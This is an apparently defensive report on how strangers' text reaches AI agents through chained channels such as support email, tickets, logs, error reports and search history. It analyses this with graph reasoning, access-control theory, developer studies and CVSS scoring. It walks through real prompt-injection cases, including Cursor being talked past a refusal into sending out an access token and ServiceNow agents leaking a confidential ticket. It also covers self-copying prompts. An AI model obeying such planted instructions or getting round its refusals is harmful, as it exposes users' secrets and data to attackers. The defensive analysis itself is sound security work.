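
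### How text moves between channels

Many companies automatically turn support emails into tickets. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a common setup in which the helpdesk service Zendesk does this and then copies the tickets into Jira, where developers track their work. Some developers also connect the coding agent Cursor to Jira so they can ask it about their tickets. A customer can then send text to Cursor by emailing support, without having an account on Zendesk, Jira or Cursor.

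Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published the attack on 1 August 2025, according to Snyk Labs' *What is the "Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click" vulnerability?* (2025). She planted a request in a Jira ticket and asked Cursor to help with the ticket. Cursor refused when the request was for API keys, but after she reworded it, Cursor found an access token in the repository and sent it out. In a second test, it found dummy Amazon credentials elsewhere on the computer. Her tests began with the ticket already in Jira, so they demonstrate only the last part of the route, but the earlier parts are ordinary product features.

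The theft could happen without a developer's approval only if Cursor was in auto-run mode. Cursor's team replied that this was a known issue and that users should connect Cursor only to services with trusted content. Users can't easily judge from Jira alone whether its content is trusted, because its list of users doesn't include the customers whose emails end up there.

Logs can carry strangers' text in the same way. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes a test of Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains log entries to Google Cloud customers. The researchers sent a web request to a mock victim's service and put an instruction in the User-Agent header, which normally identifies the browser. Google's logging service recorded the header. When the victim asked Gemini to explain the log entry, the answer included the researchers' message and a phishing link.

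The request needed no login. Tenable lists ten kinds of Google Cloud service where a public-facing system could receive such a header, so an attacker could have tried many companies at once. By the time SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the problem on 30 September, Google had fixed it by no longer making links in log summaries clickable. This changed what Gemini displays, so strangers can presumably still write to the logs.

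Error reports have a similar weakness. Many companies use a service called Sentry to collect errors from their websites, and each site contains a key for submitting them. The key is public because it can be used to submit reports but not to read them. But anyone can copy it and submit a fake error, which a coding agent may read when a developer asks it to fix the problem. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* reports 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on planted errors in controlled tests, though these are the company's own figures. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that some agents ran the attacker's code even after being told to ignore it.

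A web page can also add to a record that seems to belong entirely to the user. Tenable tested a version of Gemini that used people's search history to personalise its answers. When a victim visited the attacker's page, a script started Google searches in the victim's browser and stopped each one before the results appeared. The searches still entered the victim's history, and their terms were instructions to Gemini. Gemini later followed them and put the victim's saved information into a link that would have sent it to the attacker if clicked. The researchers had to split long instructions across several searches, and the attack became more reliable when they flooded the history with these searches. Google withdrew that version of the model.

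An assistant writes its own memory, unlike search history, and there is less evidence about who else can change it. According to Zenity's *AgentFlayer* overview, a simulated attacker who knew only a ChatGPT user's email address could take over the user's session and change ChatGPT's memory.

Finally, agents can pass text to each other. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, tested the AI agents in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for helpdesks and other internal work. He used an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. He created a ticket containing an instruction to copy in the text of another ticket, which he couldn't open. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise Costello's ticket, that agent recruited a second one, which could edit records. The second agent copied the confidential text into his ticket, where he could read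 it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The agents had the administrator's privileges because the administrator had started them, even though a much less privileged user had written the instruction. By default, ServiceNow puts agents that share a chat window in one team and lets them find each other, so an administrator can connect them without realising it. Costello called this expected behaviour under the default settings, not a bug (The Hacker News, 2025). The list of people who can write to the second agent's input therefore includes anyone who can write to something the first agent reads.

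### Calculating the full list of writers

Let W(c) be the direct writers of a channel c, as in the company's first table. One channel *feeds* another if a program, a person or the AI system can carry text from the first to the second and nobody has to approve it. The full writer population, W*(c), is then:

W*(c) = W(c) ∪ ⋃ W*(d), taken over every channel d that feeds c

So a channel's writers are its own direct writers plus all the writers, direct or indirect, of every channel that feeds it.

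The rule needs one more condition because channels can feed each other. Suppose a drive and an assistant's memory feed each other, Maya is the only person who can write directly to the drive, and nobody can write directly to the memory. Listing only Maya for both channels satisfies the rule, but so does listing Maya and Tom for both, even if Tom has no access to anything, because each channel's list can include him on the grounds that the other's does. The right answer is therefore the *smallest* solution, which includes only the people the rule requires.

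This solution can be read from a graph with a point for each channel and an arrow from d to c whenever d feeds c. W*(c) consists of everyone who can write directly to c or to any channel from which a path of arrows leads to c.

This set satisfies the rule, because any path to c from another channel must end with an arrow from a channel that feeds c. It is also the smallest such set. If d feeds e and e feeds c, the rule puts d's direct writers into W*(e), and then everyone in W*(e) into W*(c). The same argument works for a path of any length, so every solution must include all these people. Tom isn't included because no path begins at a channel he can write to.

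To calculate W*(c), a program starts at c and follows the arrows backwards. It marks each channel it visits, adds that channel's direct writers, and stops when no unmarked channels are left to visit. The marks prevent it from looping forever. The running time is proportional to the number of channels and arrows, so the search is practical even with thousands of channels. Wang and colleagues' tool performs a similar search within GitHub workflows.

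Finding the arrows takes far more work. They come from scheduled jobs, integrations and forwarding rules, which different teams may have set up years apart. The method also assumes that any text in one channel can pass to the next, but a program might copy only an email's subject line. This assumption can lead to overcounting writers, but it won't omit any unless an arrow is missing.

### The company's second table

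In the invented company, helpdesk software turns every email to the support address into a ticket. The support inbox belongs in the mailbox row because anyone can write to it. A separate program uses a language model to summarise each week's tickets and saves the summary on the shared drive. The assistant may save anything it reads to its memory, but it can't write to the other six channels.

| Channel | Fed by | Direct writers | All writers | All writers if a person must approve the summary |
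|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes | Nothing | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Shared drive | Support tickets | 460 staff and guests | Anyone | 460 staff and guests |
| Support tickets | Mailboxes | 25 agents | Anyone | Anyone |
| Default code branch | Nothing without approval | 30 committers, with a second committer's approval | The same 30 | The same 30 |
| Repository issues | Nothing | Any account on the hosting site | Any account on the hosting site | Any account on the hosting site |
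| Web search | Nothing | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Assistant's memory | All six other channels | No person | Anyone | Anyone |

The first table had three channels open to anyone, and counting indirect writers brings the total to six. Anyone can add text to the tickets by emailing the support address. That text can reach the drive through the weekly summary, and almost every channel feeds into the memory. A task that read only the drive and the code had 460 possible direct writers, but anyone who emails support could affect it too.

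The code branch stays closed because a committer must approve each merge, but an outsider may have written the merged code. The calculation is therefore worth running twice. The first run, shown in the table, leaves out routes that need approval and identifies who can add text without help. The second includes those routes and identifies who may have written the existing text, which in this company could be anyone for all seven channels.

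Employees who paste text into documents belong in the second calculation. An employee who copies a customer's email onto the drive has chosen to put it there, much as a committer chooses to accept a stranger's change. If the first calculation counted every such choice, hardly any company channel would be closed. However, an employee who pastes in a long email may not have read all of it.

If a person must approve the weekly summary, the first calculation no longer includes the arrow from the tickets to the drive. This closes the drive but leaves five channels open. The memory stays open because the mailboxes, tickets, issues and web search all feed it.

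### What summarising and approval remove

Summarizing the tickets probably removes some planted text, because a summary leaves out most of their content and invisible characters are unlikely to survive a rewrite. But the model that writes the summary also reads the planted instruction. In Tenable's test, Gemini reproduced the attacker's message and link while only explaining a log entry.

Summarising can make planted text look more trustworthy. Suppose a customer's email causes the model to add to its summary that suppliers should send invoices to a new address. That sentence then appears in a company document, saved by a company program, with no sign that it came from a customer. Pan argues in *Output As Payload* that developers should treat a model's output as untrusted in every system that uses it, as they already treat text from users.

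Making the model fill in a form helps only if the form limits what each field can contain. As Pan points out, a check can confirm that a field contains text without confirming that the text is safe. If the weekly summary contained only the number of tickets for each product, with product names from the company's list, a stranger could change the numbers by sending more emails but couldn't add a sentence. The analyst could then remove the arrow from the tickets to the drive, because a writer is someone who can add text of their choosing.

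Human approval ensures that someone sees text before it enters a channel. Any further protection depends on what the approver checks. Someone who reads only the summary would probably remove an odd command addressed to an AI system, but the new address for invoices might look normal to them. To catch it, they would have to check the summary against the tickets, which would use up much of the time the summary saved.

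The number of approvals also matters. Zenity Labs say auto-run mode is common because approving every action "is exhausting". Someone who approves one summary a week has much less to review, so they are more likely to stay careful.

Requiring approval for an agent's actions does not change who can write the text it reads. AppOmni recommends that ServiceNow customers require a user's approval before an agent changes records or sends email. This could well have stopped Costello's attack, but only after the agent had read his instruction.

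### Instructions that copy themselves

A *self-propagating prompt* is an instruction that makes an AI system copy it into another channel, where the same system or another one will read it. The company's assistant can write only to its own memory. It could therefore be made to save an emailed instruction there, which could affect later tasks, but it couldn't send the instruction anywhere else.

If the company let the assistant send email, the instruction could be to forward the message to the user's colleagues, whose assistants would then read it. The copies would come from colleagues' accounts, so a filter that excluded outside senders would stop only the original. In the ServiceNow test, the agent copied a confidential ticket rather than the instruction, but an agent that can edit records could copy either.

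Loops like this don't add anyone to the list of writers, because a person who can write to one channel in a loop can already write to all the others, directly or indirectly. But they make planted text harder to remove, because deleting the original email leaves the copies in place. The analyst can see where to look for copies by following the arrows in the same graph forwards. From an email sent to the support address, the arrows lead to the tickets, the drive and the assistant's memory.

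### The same problem in access-control theory

Researchers studied a closely related problem in the 1970s, when many people shared one computer and could pass their access rights to each other. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents such a system as a table. Each row is a user or a running program, each column is something they might access, such as a file, and each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over that item. The system has a fixed set of commands, each of which checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, changes the table, for example by adding a right or creating a file.

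Their *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it before. The owner of a file can usually share it with anyone, so the answer would trivially be yes. The analyst therefore first removes the owner and anyone else they trust not to give the right away. The same reasoning applies to the summary's approver in the company's table. The drive counts as closed only if the company trusts the approver not to let planted text through.

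Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. They showed that the table can simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A chain of users represents the tape, and each user's rights over itself record the symbol at that position. Another right marks the machine's current position and state. The commands reproduce the machine's moves, so a particular right appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict this for every machine, so none can answer the safety question for every table.

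The paper stresses that this doesn't rule out an answer for a particular system. If no command can create new users or files, an algorithm can always find the answer, though it may take far too long. There is also an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, but the paper calls these systems "not terribly realistic". Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the paper, described in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. One is in a proof about these one-change systems, and neither overturns the general result.

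Calculating W* is much easier because it takes the channels, permissions and feeds as fixed and only traces where text can go. Bishop and Snyder (1979) drew this distinction between permissions and information in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*. They used the take-grant model, a graph whose arrows show who can read or write to what, and who can take rights from others or grant them. A *de jure* transfer uses permission that the system gives, while a *de facto* transfer moves the information without necessarily giving the recipient that permission.

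In one example, Charlie has a file that Baker can't read, but both can use a shared mailbox. If Charlie copies the file into the mailbox, Baker can read the copy without having permission to read the original.

Most of the paper is about who can end up reading something. At the end, Bishop and Snyder point out that swapping "read" and "write" throughout gives the conditions for writing, which they call "can·tell". For the company, the reasoning goes like this:

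1. A stranger can write to the support inbox, and the helpdesk software reads it. The stranger can therefore, in effect, write to the helpdesk software.
2. The helpdesk software can write to the tickets. The stranger can therefore, in effect, write to the tickets.

Repeating both steps with the program that writes the summary takes the stranger's text to the drive. As with W*, a search through the graph can test any pair in time proportional to the graph's size. The model also requires a person or program at each step, because a file can't copy itself into another file. The analyst can therefore check that every arrow between channels has a named person or program that moves the text. An arrow without one is probably a mistake.

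Bishop and Snyder assume that everyone involved cooperates, which they admit may be unrealistic. They suggest counting how many people would have to help, since a large group is harder to recruit. The assumption fits today's automated feeds better than it fit people sharing a computer, because helpdesk software copies every email without anyone having to agree. For the company, the useful count is the number of people who must approve a text along its route.

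The two kinds of transfer can also combine. In some of his other tests, Costello planted text that caused a ServiceNow agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. That user started as an indirect writer and became a direct writer with far more access. An analyst who treats permissions as fixed would miss this change.

If an assistant can share folders or add users, the analyst can assume that anyone who can write to the assistant's input can obtain any access the assistant is able to grant. The analyst adds those people as direct writers of the channels concerned and repeats the calculation until the lists stop growing, which always happens if the set of channels is fixed. The result will usually be an overcount, since the assistant may refuse many requests, but it shows how many channels a stranger could write to if the assistant agreed.

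## Why do development teams undercount the writers?

The invented company's first table listed 25 writers for its support tickets, although anyone who emailed the support address could write to them. The analyst had checked the helpdesk's accounts correctly, but customers don't need an account. Mistakes like this come from checking something close to the right thing:

| What the team checks | A writer it can miss |
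|---|---|
| Which system holds the text | A publisher whose blurb is in the library's own catalogue |
| Who can read the text | A stranger who emails a private mailbox |
| Which accounts can write | A visitor who fills in a public web form |
| Who can start the agent | A stranger whose bug report a maintainer asks the agent to fix |
| Whose name is on the website or tool | A customer who posts a review on a shop's site |
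| What a person sees on the page | A contributor who hides text in an HTML comment |
| A list made before the latest integration | A customer whose emails now reach the developers' tickets |

Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, but a team may think only of the colleagues and customers who send most of the messages. With an approved website, the team may think of the organisation that owns the domain and forget the people who post reviews or buy advertisements there. Anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request, but the team may think only of the project's regular developers.

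These accounts are guesses, because no published study seems to have asked developers to list a system's writers and compared their answers with a correct list. Counts of vulnerable systems and red-team reports, such as NVIDIA's finding of broad write access to retrieval stores, show that exposure is common. But they can't show whether the developers overlooked the outsiders or knew about them and went ahead. Interviews and surveys are better evidence of what developers believe, but they mostly cover security in general.

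### Do developers think about planted instructions at all?

The closest direct evidence comes from *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 28 independent developers in China who build and release AI agents alone or in small groups. Only one of them brought up prompt injection without a cue, comparing it to attacks on databases. Eight recognised that someone could attack their product, for example by using a crafted prompt to extract its stored knowledge. One described a user who made an AI presenter meow by posting an on-screen comment that began with "developer mode" and told the presenter it was a cat.

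In the examples that the paper quotes, the attacker is someone using the product. This fits what Willison (2025) complains about in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: many people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something embarrassing. He writes that developers who make this mistake often decide the problem doesn't concern them. They would also have little reason to list anyone except users. Willison is drawing on experience and gives no figures, but he has followed prompt injection since he coined the term.

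Zhang and colleagues go too far when they call the developers "blind" to prompt injection. One participant had learned to counter it in training at a company, and others who didn't mention it may still have known about it. The sample also limits what the study can show about larger companies. Only one participant had a background in security or privacy, all were volunteers, and the researchers excluded people who built agents for companies or start-ups.

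*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports interviews with 15 practitioners at European start-ups, most of whom lacked an adequate understanding of how to secure machine-learning systems. The study was done before assistants that read people's email were common, so it is mainly useful as history.

Even a perfect study of this kind would not fully answer the question. Anyone who builds an email assistant knows that strangers send email, but they may not know that an email can give the assistant instructions. A developer who doesn't know this could list every sender correctly and still see no reason to worry about them. The interviews are mostly evidence about this kind of ignorance, rather than about failure to identify the writers.

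### Storage, readers and accounts

Developers seem to think a lot about who might see their data. In the interviews by Zhang and colleagues, 15 of the 28 acknowledged the risk of leaks. They described safeguards that limit reading, such as collecting less data, encrypting it, running models locally and, in one children's app, letting parents see only summaries of their child's chats.

A larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), found similar worries among 201 developers who work with coding agents. 68% were very or extremely concerned about leaks of personal data, and the same share about leaks of secrets such as passwords. Excessive permissions and insecure code each worried 64%, and unsafe commands 62%. These concerns are about what an agent reveals or does, rather than who wrote what it reads. This is only indirect evidence that developers check who can read data but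 forget who can write it, because someone can worry about leaks and still know exactly who writes to a mailbox.

GTKlondike's 2023 diagram is a clearer example because it listed no threat from people writing to the private data store, but it is only one early example.

For the mistakes about storage and accounts, the evidence shows only that systems were exposed, not that teams made those mistakes. For example, visitors without an account could write to customer records in Salesforce through a web form, but the companies that put up those forms must have known that the public would fill them in. They may not have connected the form with the agent that later read the records.

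Extended reality, which includes virtual and augmented reality, offers a possible parallel. *From Perception to Protection* describes interviews with 23 professional developers in that field, who were often unaware that design decisions, such as letting users add their own content, can make security and privacy threats worse.

### Controls on who starts the agent

We can learn a little about what developers were thinking from vulnerability counts that include the defences they chose. Wang and colleagues traced outsiders' text to something sensitive in 881 GitHub workflows. Access controls built into the AI component protected 335 of them. Developers had added an effective check of their own to only 56, including 29 that also had the built-in protection.

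Most of the protection therefore came from the component's developers. Perhaps few workflow authors thought about outsiders, or perhaps those whose component already had a control saw no need to add another. Neither explanation is evidence that anyone confused checking who starts the agent with checking whose text it reads.

Many of the vulnerable workflows (Wang and colleagues don't give a number) relied on a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore prompt injection. The developers evidently expected hostile text. Their mistake was choosing a weak defence, and a longer list of writers might not have changed that choice.

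### Names and appearances

Of the seven mistakes, trusting a tool's name and reputation has the best evidence. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) studies the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to outside tools. Its user study appears to have had 20 participants, based on the reported percentages, and most were developers or researchers in software engineering or AI. At least 14 said that star ratings, verified icons and a platform's security assurances could increase their trust and make them less vigilant.

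Even participants with experience in security and development showed limited awareness that a tool's description could contain instructions for the model. They focused on older concerns, such as how the tool's code handled files and databases. One of the researchers' malicious tools was presented as a way to look up the price of a cryptocurrency, but its description also contained an instruction to report a price 10% too low, which someone who checked only the code could miss.

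This is a small study of people choosing tools, none of whom had to write a threat model. Someone who trusts a supplier might still correctly list it as a writer. But Zhang and colleagues found something similar among people building products. Of their 28 developers, 21 rarely read formal documents such as privacy policies before connecting an outside service. One developer said they would need the service whatever the document said.

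*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) lists recurring developer mistakes. One is treating tool descriptions as helpful hints and overlooking their effect on security. Another is cleaning the ordinary text a model receives but not the text that software extracts from screenshots and scans. The list draws on known threats and recurring errors, and the paper does not measure how many developers make each mistake.

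A reviewer can make a related mistake by checking the displayed page when the agent reads the raw text. The displayed page can also differ between websites. Nakibly and Babo point out that GitHub removes styling that could hide part of a README, the file that introduces a project, while package registries and some code editors' previews apply it. Someone who checks the file on a registry could therefore miss a line that GitHub would display.

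One study found hidden text for AI systems in the READMEs of 107 repositories, including four attacks. A project's maintainers normally write its README, and its readers include the AI agents of anyone who uses the project's code. When a team adopts a library, that library's maintainers may therefore become writers to the team's AI system. The study didn't test whether human reviewers know they could be missing hidden text.

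### New integrations

Adding a tool can bring in new writers along with new data. Willison argues that MCP makes this likely because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. His example is a GitHub tool that can read private repositories and also public issues, which strangers may have written. A developer who installs it to work on private code also lets those strangers write to the agent's input.

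Research on threat modelling gives some reason to expect people to miss connections of this kind. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) describes blind spots in student teams' work. In two of the student groups, most teams with a middling score had drawn only a high-level data-flow diagram, not a detailed one showing all the components and trust boundaries. Teams could also receive that score if they protected individual components but did not address threats from interactions between them. A later group did discuss such interactions.

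An analyst who leaves out the connection between a helpdesk and a ticket system will also leave out the customers who write through it. But the study was of students working on general software, and it didn't count missing writers. There also seems to be no study of whether professional teams update their threat models after an integration.

### Do teams know about the writers and accept the risk?

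Some teams may list the writers correctly and accept the risk because the product needs strangers' text. This would look like undercounting to someone who saw only the finished system.

Security practitioners know about prompt injection. The OWASP list of the main risks in language-model applications, published on 4 August 2026, ranked it first for the third time in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. But people who help rank security risks probably know more about them than the average product team does.

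Knowing about a risk may also change little. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 147 of the 201 developers (73%) had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents. They were no more careful about approving agents' actions than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action. Approving actions is a different task from listing writers, but these results weaken the assumption that insecure designs come from ignorance.

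Teams also sometimes give up a safeguard to keep a product useful. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) mentions a production system whose developers left out masking for sensitive fields because it would have removed functions that users needed. This concerned what the system could read, but a team could make the same decision about who can write to it.

The GitHub results give some support to both explanations. Of the 496 exploitable workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed, 153 contained problems that others had already reported but nobody had fixed. Some of those maintainers may have accepted the risk, while others may have abandoned the project or never read the report. Few maintainers replied to the researchers' own reports, but most who did fixed the problem, which suggests that they hadn't deliberately accepted the risk. However, maintainers who answer security reports are probably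 more willing than most to act on them.

A third possibility is that everyone expects someone else to deal with the problem. Ten of the 28 developers interviewed by Zhang and colleagues placed responsibility on others, such as the platforms they used, and nine put off security and privacy work. In *Beyond the Protocol*, 80% of participants thought that platforms should act as security gatekeepers, but the researchers found lenient checks when they uploaded malicious tools to three platforms. Google's component for running Gemini in GitHub workflows originally had no default control on who could start it, which left that control to each workflow's author. If nobody lists the writers, the team never counted them, so it neither undercounted them nor accepted the risk they pose.

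The explanation probably differs between channels. It is hard to believe that a team doesn't know strangers can write to an ordinary inbox or a public issue tracker, since both exist to receive messages from strangers. It is much more plausible that a team overlooks who can write tool descriptions, hidden text and emails that pass through two other systems before an agent reads them. Accepting a risk also requires some idea of who poses it. If a team knowingly accepts text from its customers but doesn't know that everyone else on the internet can write too, it has accepted only the risk from its customers.

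### How a study could measure undercounting

Researchers could give developers access to the code and settings of a working system like the invented company's and ask them to list everyone who can write to each channel. The researchers would need a correct list to compare the answers with, and they could check that list by trying to add text from unconnected accounts. They shouldn't mention prompt injection beforehand, since that would lead the developers to think about outsiders.

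The score should count groups instead of individuals, because a channel open to anyone has no useful headcount. If W\*(c) is the set of groups that can write to channel c, directly or indirectly, and L(c) is the set that a participant lists, then:

share missed = (number of groups in W\*(c) but not in L(c)) ÷ (number of groups in W\*(c))

Suppose the correct groups for the support tickets are helpdesk agents and people outside the helpdesk who email support. A participant who lists only the agents misses half of them. The researchers should also count the groups that participants add wrongly, or someone could get a perfect score by writing "anyone" in every row.

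To test the mistake about readers, the researchers could ask half the participants who has access to each channel and the other half who can put text there. They could also test whether diagrams help. Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, ran an experiment of this type in which participants did security tasks both with the source code alone and with a data-flow diagram linked to the code.

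Afterwards, the researchers would show participants the groups they had missed and ask whether they would change the design. If participants who had left out strangers now wanted to remove a tool, that would be evidence of undercounting, whereas listing strangers from the start and keeping the design would be evidence of accepted risk. People may be more careful in an experiment than at work, so the researchers should repeat the exercise with teams' own products.

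Development teams may well undercount writers, as people do with readers. Bernstein and others found in 2013 that people underestimate how many others read their posts. The analogy is limited, because someone who posts has little way to see the audience, while a development team can look up many of its system's writers.

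## How does the list of writers change the threat model?

The invented company listed 460 writers for its shared drive, then found that anyone could write to it by emailing support. This discovery adds attackers to the threat model, lowers the privilege an attack needs, reveals a new path from a stranger to the company's data, and changes which controls the company should build first.

Suppose the company now plans to let its assistant send email. If a stranger's instruction reaches the drive through the weekly ticket summary, the assistant could read it and email the stranger a confidential file.

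### Who counts as an attacker?

A threat model for a shared drive normally includes someone who breaks in and an employee who abuses their access, but the stranger does neither. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes an attacker who "controls content, not code". This attacker can write an email or a support ticket but can't change the agent's software, tools or rules.

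Most writers will never attack anything, so the analyst needs a way to choose which groups to include. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), a method for assessing the risks of AI agents, includes a possible attacker only if that person has a credible motive and a workable way to reach the system. The list of writers shows who has access. An analyst with only the company's first table would have left dishonest customers out of the drive's threat model because they appeared to have no way to write to it. The second table shows that they do, so they belong in the model.

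| Possible attacker | How their text reaches the drive | Possible motive | Included when only direct writers counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | They save a document | A grievance or money | Yes |
| Guest from a partner firm | They edit a document | Commercial information | Yes |
| Thief with a stolen staff or guest account | They edit a document | Data to sell | Yes |
| Dishonest customer | They email support | Other customers' data, or a refund | No |
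| Competitor | They email support | The customer list | No |
| Stranger with no particular target | They send the same email to many companies | Anything valuable | No |

Van hamme and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a developer runs an online booking service and uses OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to answer customers' emails. They consider a malicious customer the most realistic attacker, because customers are supposed to email the service and need little skill to write a convincing message. They also include a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. In their example of an accident, the developer asks the assistant to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and it cancels the paid ones too. Nobody planted anything, so even a complete list of writers wouldn't reveal this risk.

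### What privilege does an attack need?

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a security flaw from 0 to 10. One of its inputs is Privileges Required, the access an attacker must have before the attack starts. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* defines three levels. None means no access, Low means roughly an ordinary user's access, and High means significant control, such as an administrator's.

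The analyst can take this value from the list of writers by finding the group that needs the least access. To see how much it matters, consider a flaw that exposes confidential data but doesn't let the attacker change or delete anything. The attack works over a network, has low complexity, needs no action from another person, and affects only systems under the same security authority ("unchanged scope"). For this case, the formulas in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* reduce to:

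score = (6.42 × 0.56) + (8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × P), rounded up to one decimal place

Here 0.56 is the weight for a high loss of confidentiality. The values 0.85, 0.77 and 0.85 are the weights for network access, low complexity and no user interaction, and P is the weight for privileges.

| Privileges required | P | Result before rounding | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.27 | 4.83 | 4.9 | Medium |
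| Low | 0.62 | 6.43 | 6.5 | Medium |
| None | 0.85 | 7.48 | 7.5 | High |

A stranger needs only the support address to attack the drive. The company had counted only direct writers, so an attack seemed to require a staff or guest account, and the drive scored 6.5. Including indirect writers raises the score to 7.5 and the severity from Medium to High.

If a person must approve each weekly summary, the stranger still needs no account but has to get a text past that person. CVSS treats the approval as required user interaction, which has the same weight (0.62) as low privileges, so the score falls back to 6.5.

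These scores assume that the assistant reads the drive on a schedule. If it reads the drive only when an employee asks a question, the attack already requires user interaction. Counting indirect writers then raises the score from 5.7 to 6.5, both of which are Medium. Requiring approval for the summary would not change the score, because CVSS has only one level of required interaction.

Free accounts are harder to classify. Anyone who opens an issue in the company's public repository needs an account on the hosting site, but None fits better than Low because CERT/CC's *Privileges Required* explains that accounts people can create for themselves generally don't count as a privilege requirement. Specialists also disagree about particular flaws. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) lists one that HiddenLayer, an AI security company, rated Low and an analyst at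 the US National Vulnerability Database rated None.

A software supplier can't know that one of its customers has connected a helpdesk to a shared drive. FIRST therefore lets an organisation replace the published value with its own, called Modified Privileges Required. The specification's example is a function that needs high privileges by default but none in a particular organisation. The company's second table is a good reason to make the same kind of correction for its drive.

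Privileges Required is still a crude summary of the list. The 25 helpdesk agents and the 460 people with access to the drive both count as Low, and removing all 60 guests wouldn't change the score. The score also doesn't measure the probability of an attack, and FIRST suggests that organisations also consider factors outside CVSS when deciding what to fix.

### How likely is a hostile writer?

A simple model gives each of n writers the same probability p of being hostile, independently of the others. Each writer is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one hostile writer is therefore:

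1 − (1 − p)^n

With an invented p of 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Writers | Probability of at least one hostile writer |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% |
| 400 | 3.9% |
| 460 | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% |

For small groups, the result is close to n × p, so doubling the number of writers roughly doubles the risk. For a channel open to anyone, the exact number of writers hardly matters, and the company should assume that someone hostile can write to it.

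Removing the 60 guests would lower the drive's figure only from 4.5% to 3.9%, but this assumes that guests are no more likely to be hostile than staff. If each guest were ten times as likely to be hostile as a staff member, the starting figure would be 9.5%, and removing the guests would cut it by more than half.

Independence is also a poor assumption. One phishing campaign can take over several accounts, and a dispute with a partner firm could turn many of its guests hostile at once. The probability of at least one hostile writer ranges from 0.01%, if all 460 writers become hostile together or not at all, to 4.6%, if no two are ever hostile at the same time. The independent model gives a figure close to the top of this range, so it can greatly overstate that probability for a given p.

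For channels that need approval, the same assumption can make the risk look too small. The company's code branch requires a second committer to approve each change. If its 30 committers were independent, the chance that at least two were hostile would be about 1 in 230,000. If a single password theft could compromise all their accounts, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10,000. A hostile committer may also need only a careless colleague to approve the change.

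The hardest number to justify is p, because it depends on what an attacker could gain. The hireEZ CVs, whose writers wanted a job, contained hidden instructions to a model more than 2,000 times as often as public GitHub text contained hidden attacks. The comparison is rough because the studies used different methods and counted documents instead of people.

If the company lets its assistant send email, the same people can still write to the drive, but each of them has more to gain from planting an instruction. A new tool can therefore increase p without adding anyone to the list. Since nobody can measure p well for a single company, the formula is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting attacks.

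### Which paths lead from a writer to harm?

A hostile writer can do little if the assistant can't take harmful actions. Three widely used ideas connect what an agent reads to what it can do.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker may be able to steal data from an agent that has all three. Loading an image or offering the user a link can count as external communication.

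Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this to other kinds of harm. It lists three properties: [A] processing untrustworthy inputs, [B] having access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] changing something or communicating externally. An agent may have any two of these in one session, but if it has all three, it needs supervision, such as human approval.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses *source* for a way to influence the agent and *sink* for an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Wang and colleagues used the same terms for their tool, which traced text through GitHub workflows.

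| Framework | What the writer provides | What the agent must also have | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Untrusted content | Private data and external communication | Data theft |
| Rule of Two | Untrustworthy input [A] | Sensitive access [B], and the ability to change things or communicate [C] | Data theft and harmful changes |
| Source and sink | A source | A sink | Any dangerous action |

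An analyst who uses any of these has to know whether a hostile person could have written the agent's input. Suppose the assistant reads only the drive and sends email. If the company counts only its staff and guests as writers, and trusts them, the assistant appears to have properties B and C but not A, so it can act alone under Meta's rule. But messages sent to the support inbox also reach the drive, so the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. The design broke the rule from the start, but the company couldn't see this until it found that path.

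Meta describes three ways to make an email assistant follow the rule. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders (BC), work without access to sensitive data (AC), or send email only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft (AB). Only the BC design depends on identifying the writers correctly, because the other two limit the damage even if the company has overlooked a writer.

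Meta applies the rule to each session, so starting a new one should clear out untrusted text. But if the company's assistant loads its memory every time, it also reloads any untrusted text saved there. Unless the company controls what enters the memory, every session has property A.

Meta says the rule is not meant to prevent less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation. An assistant that can't send or change anything could still falsely tell an employee that a supplier has a new invoice address.

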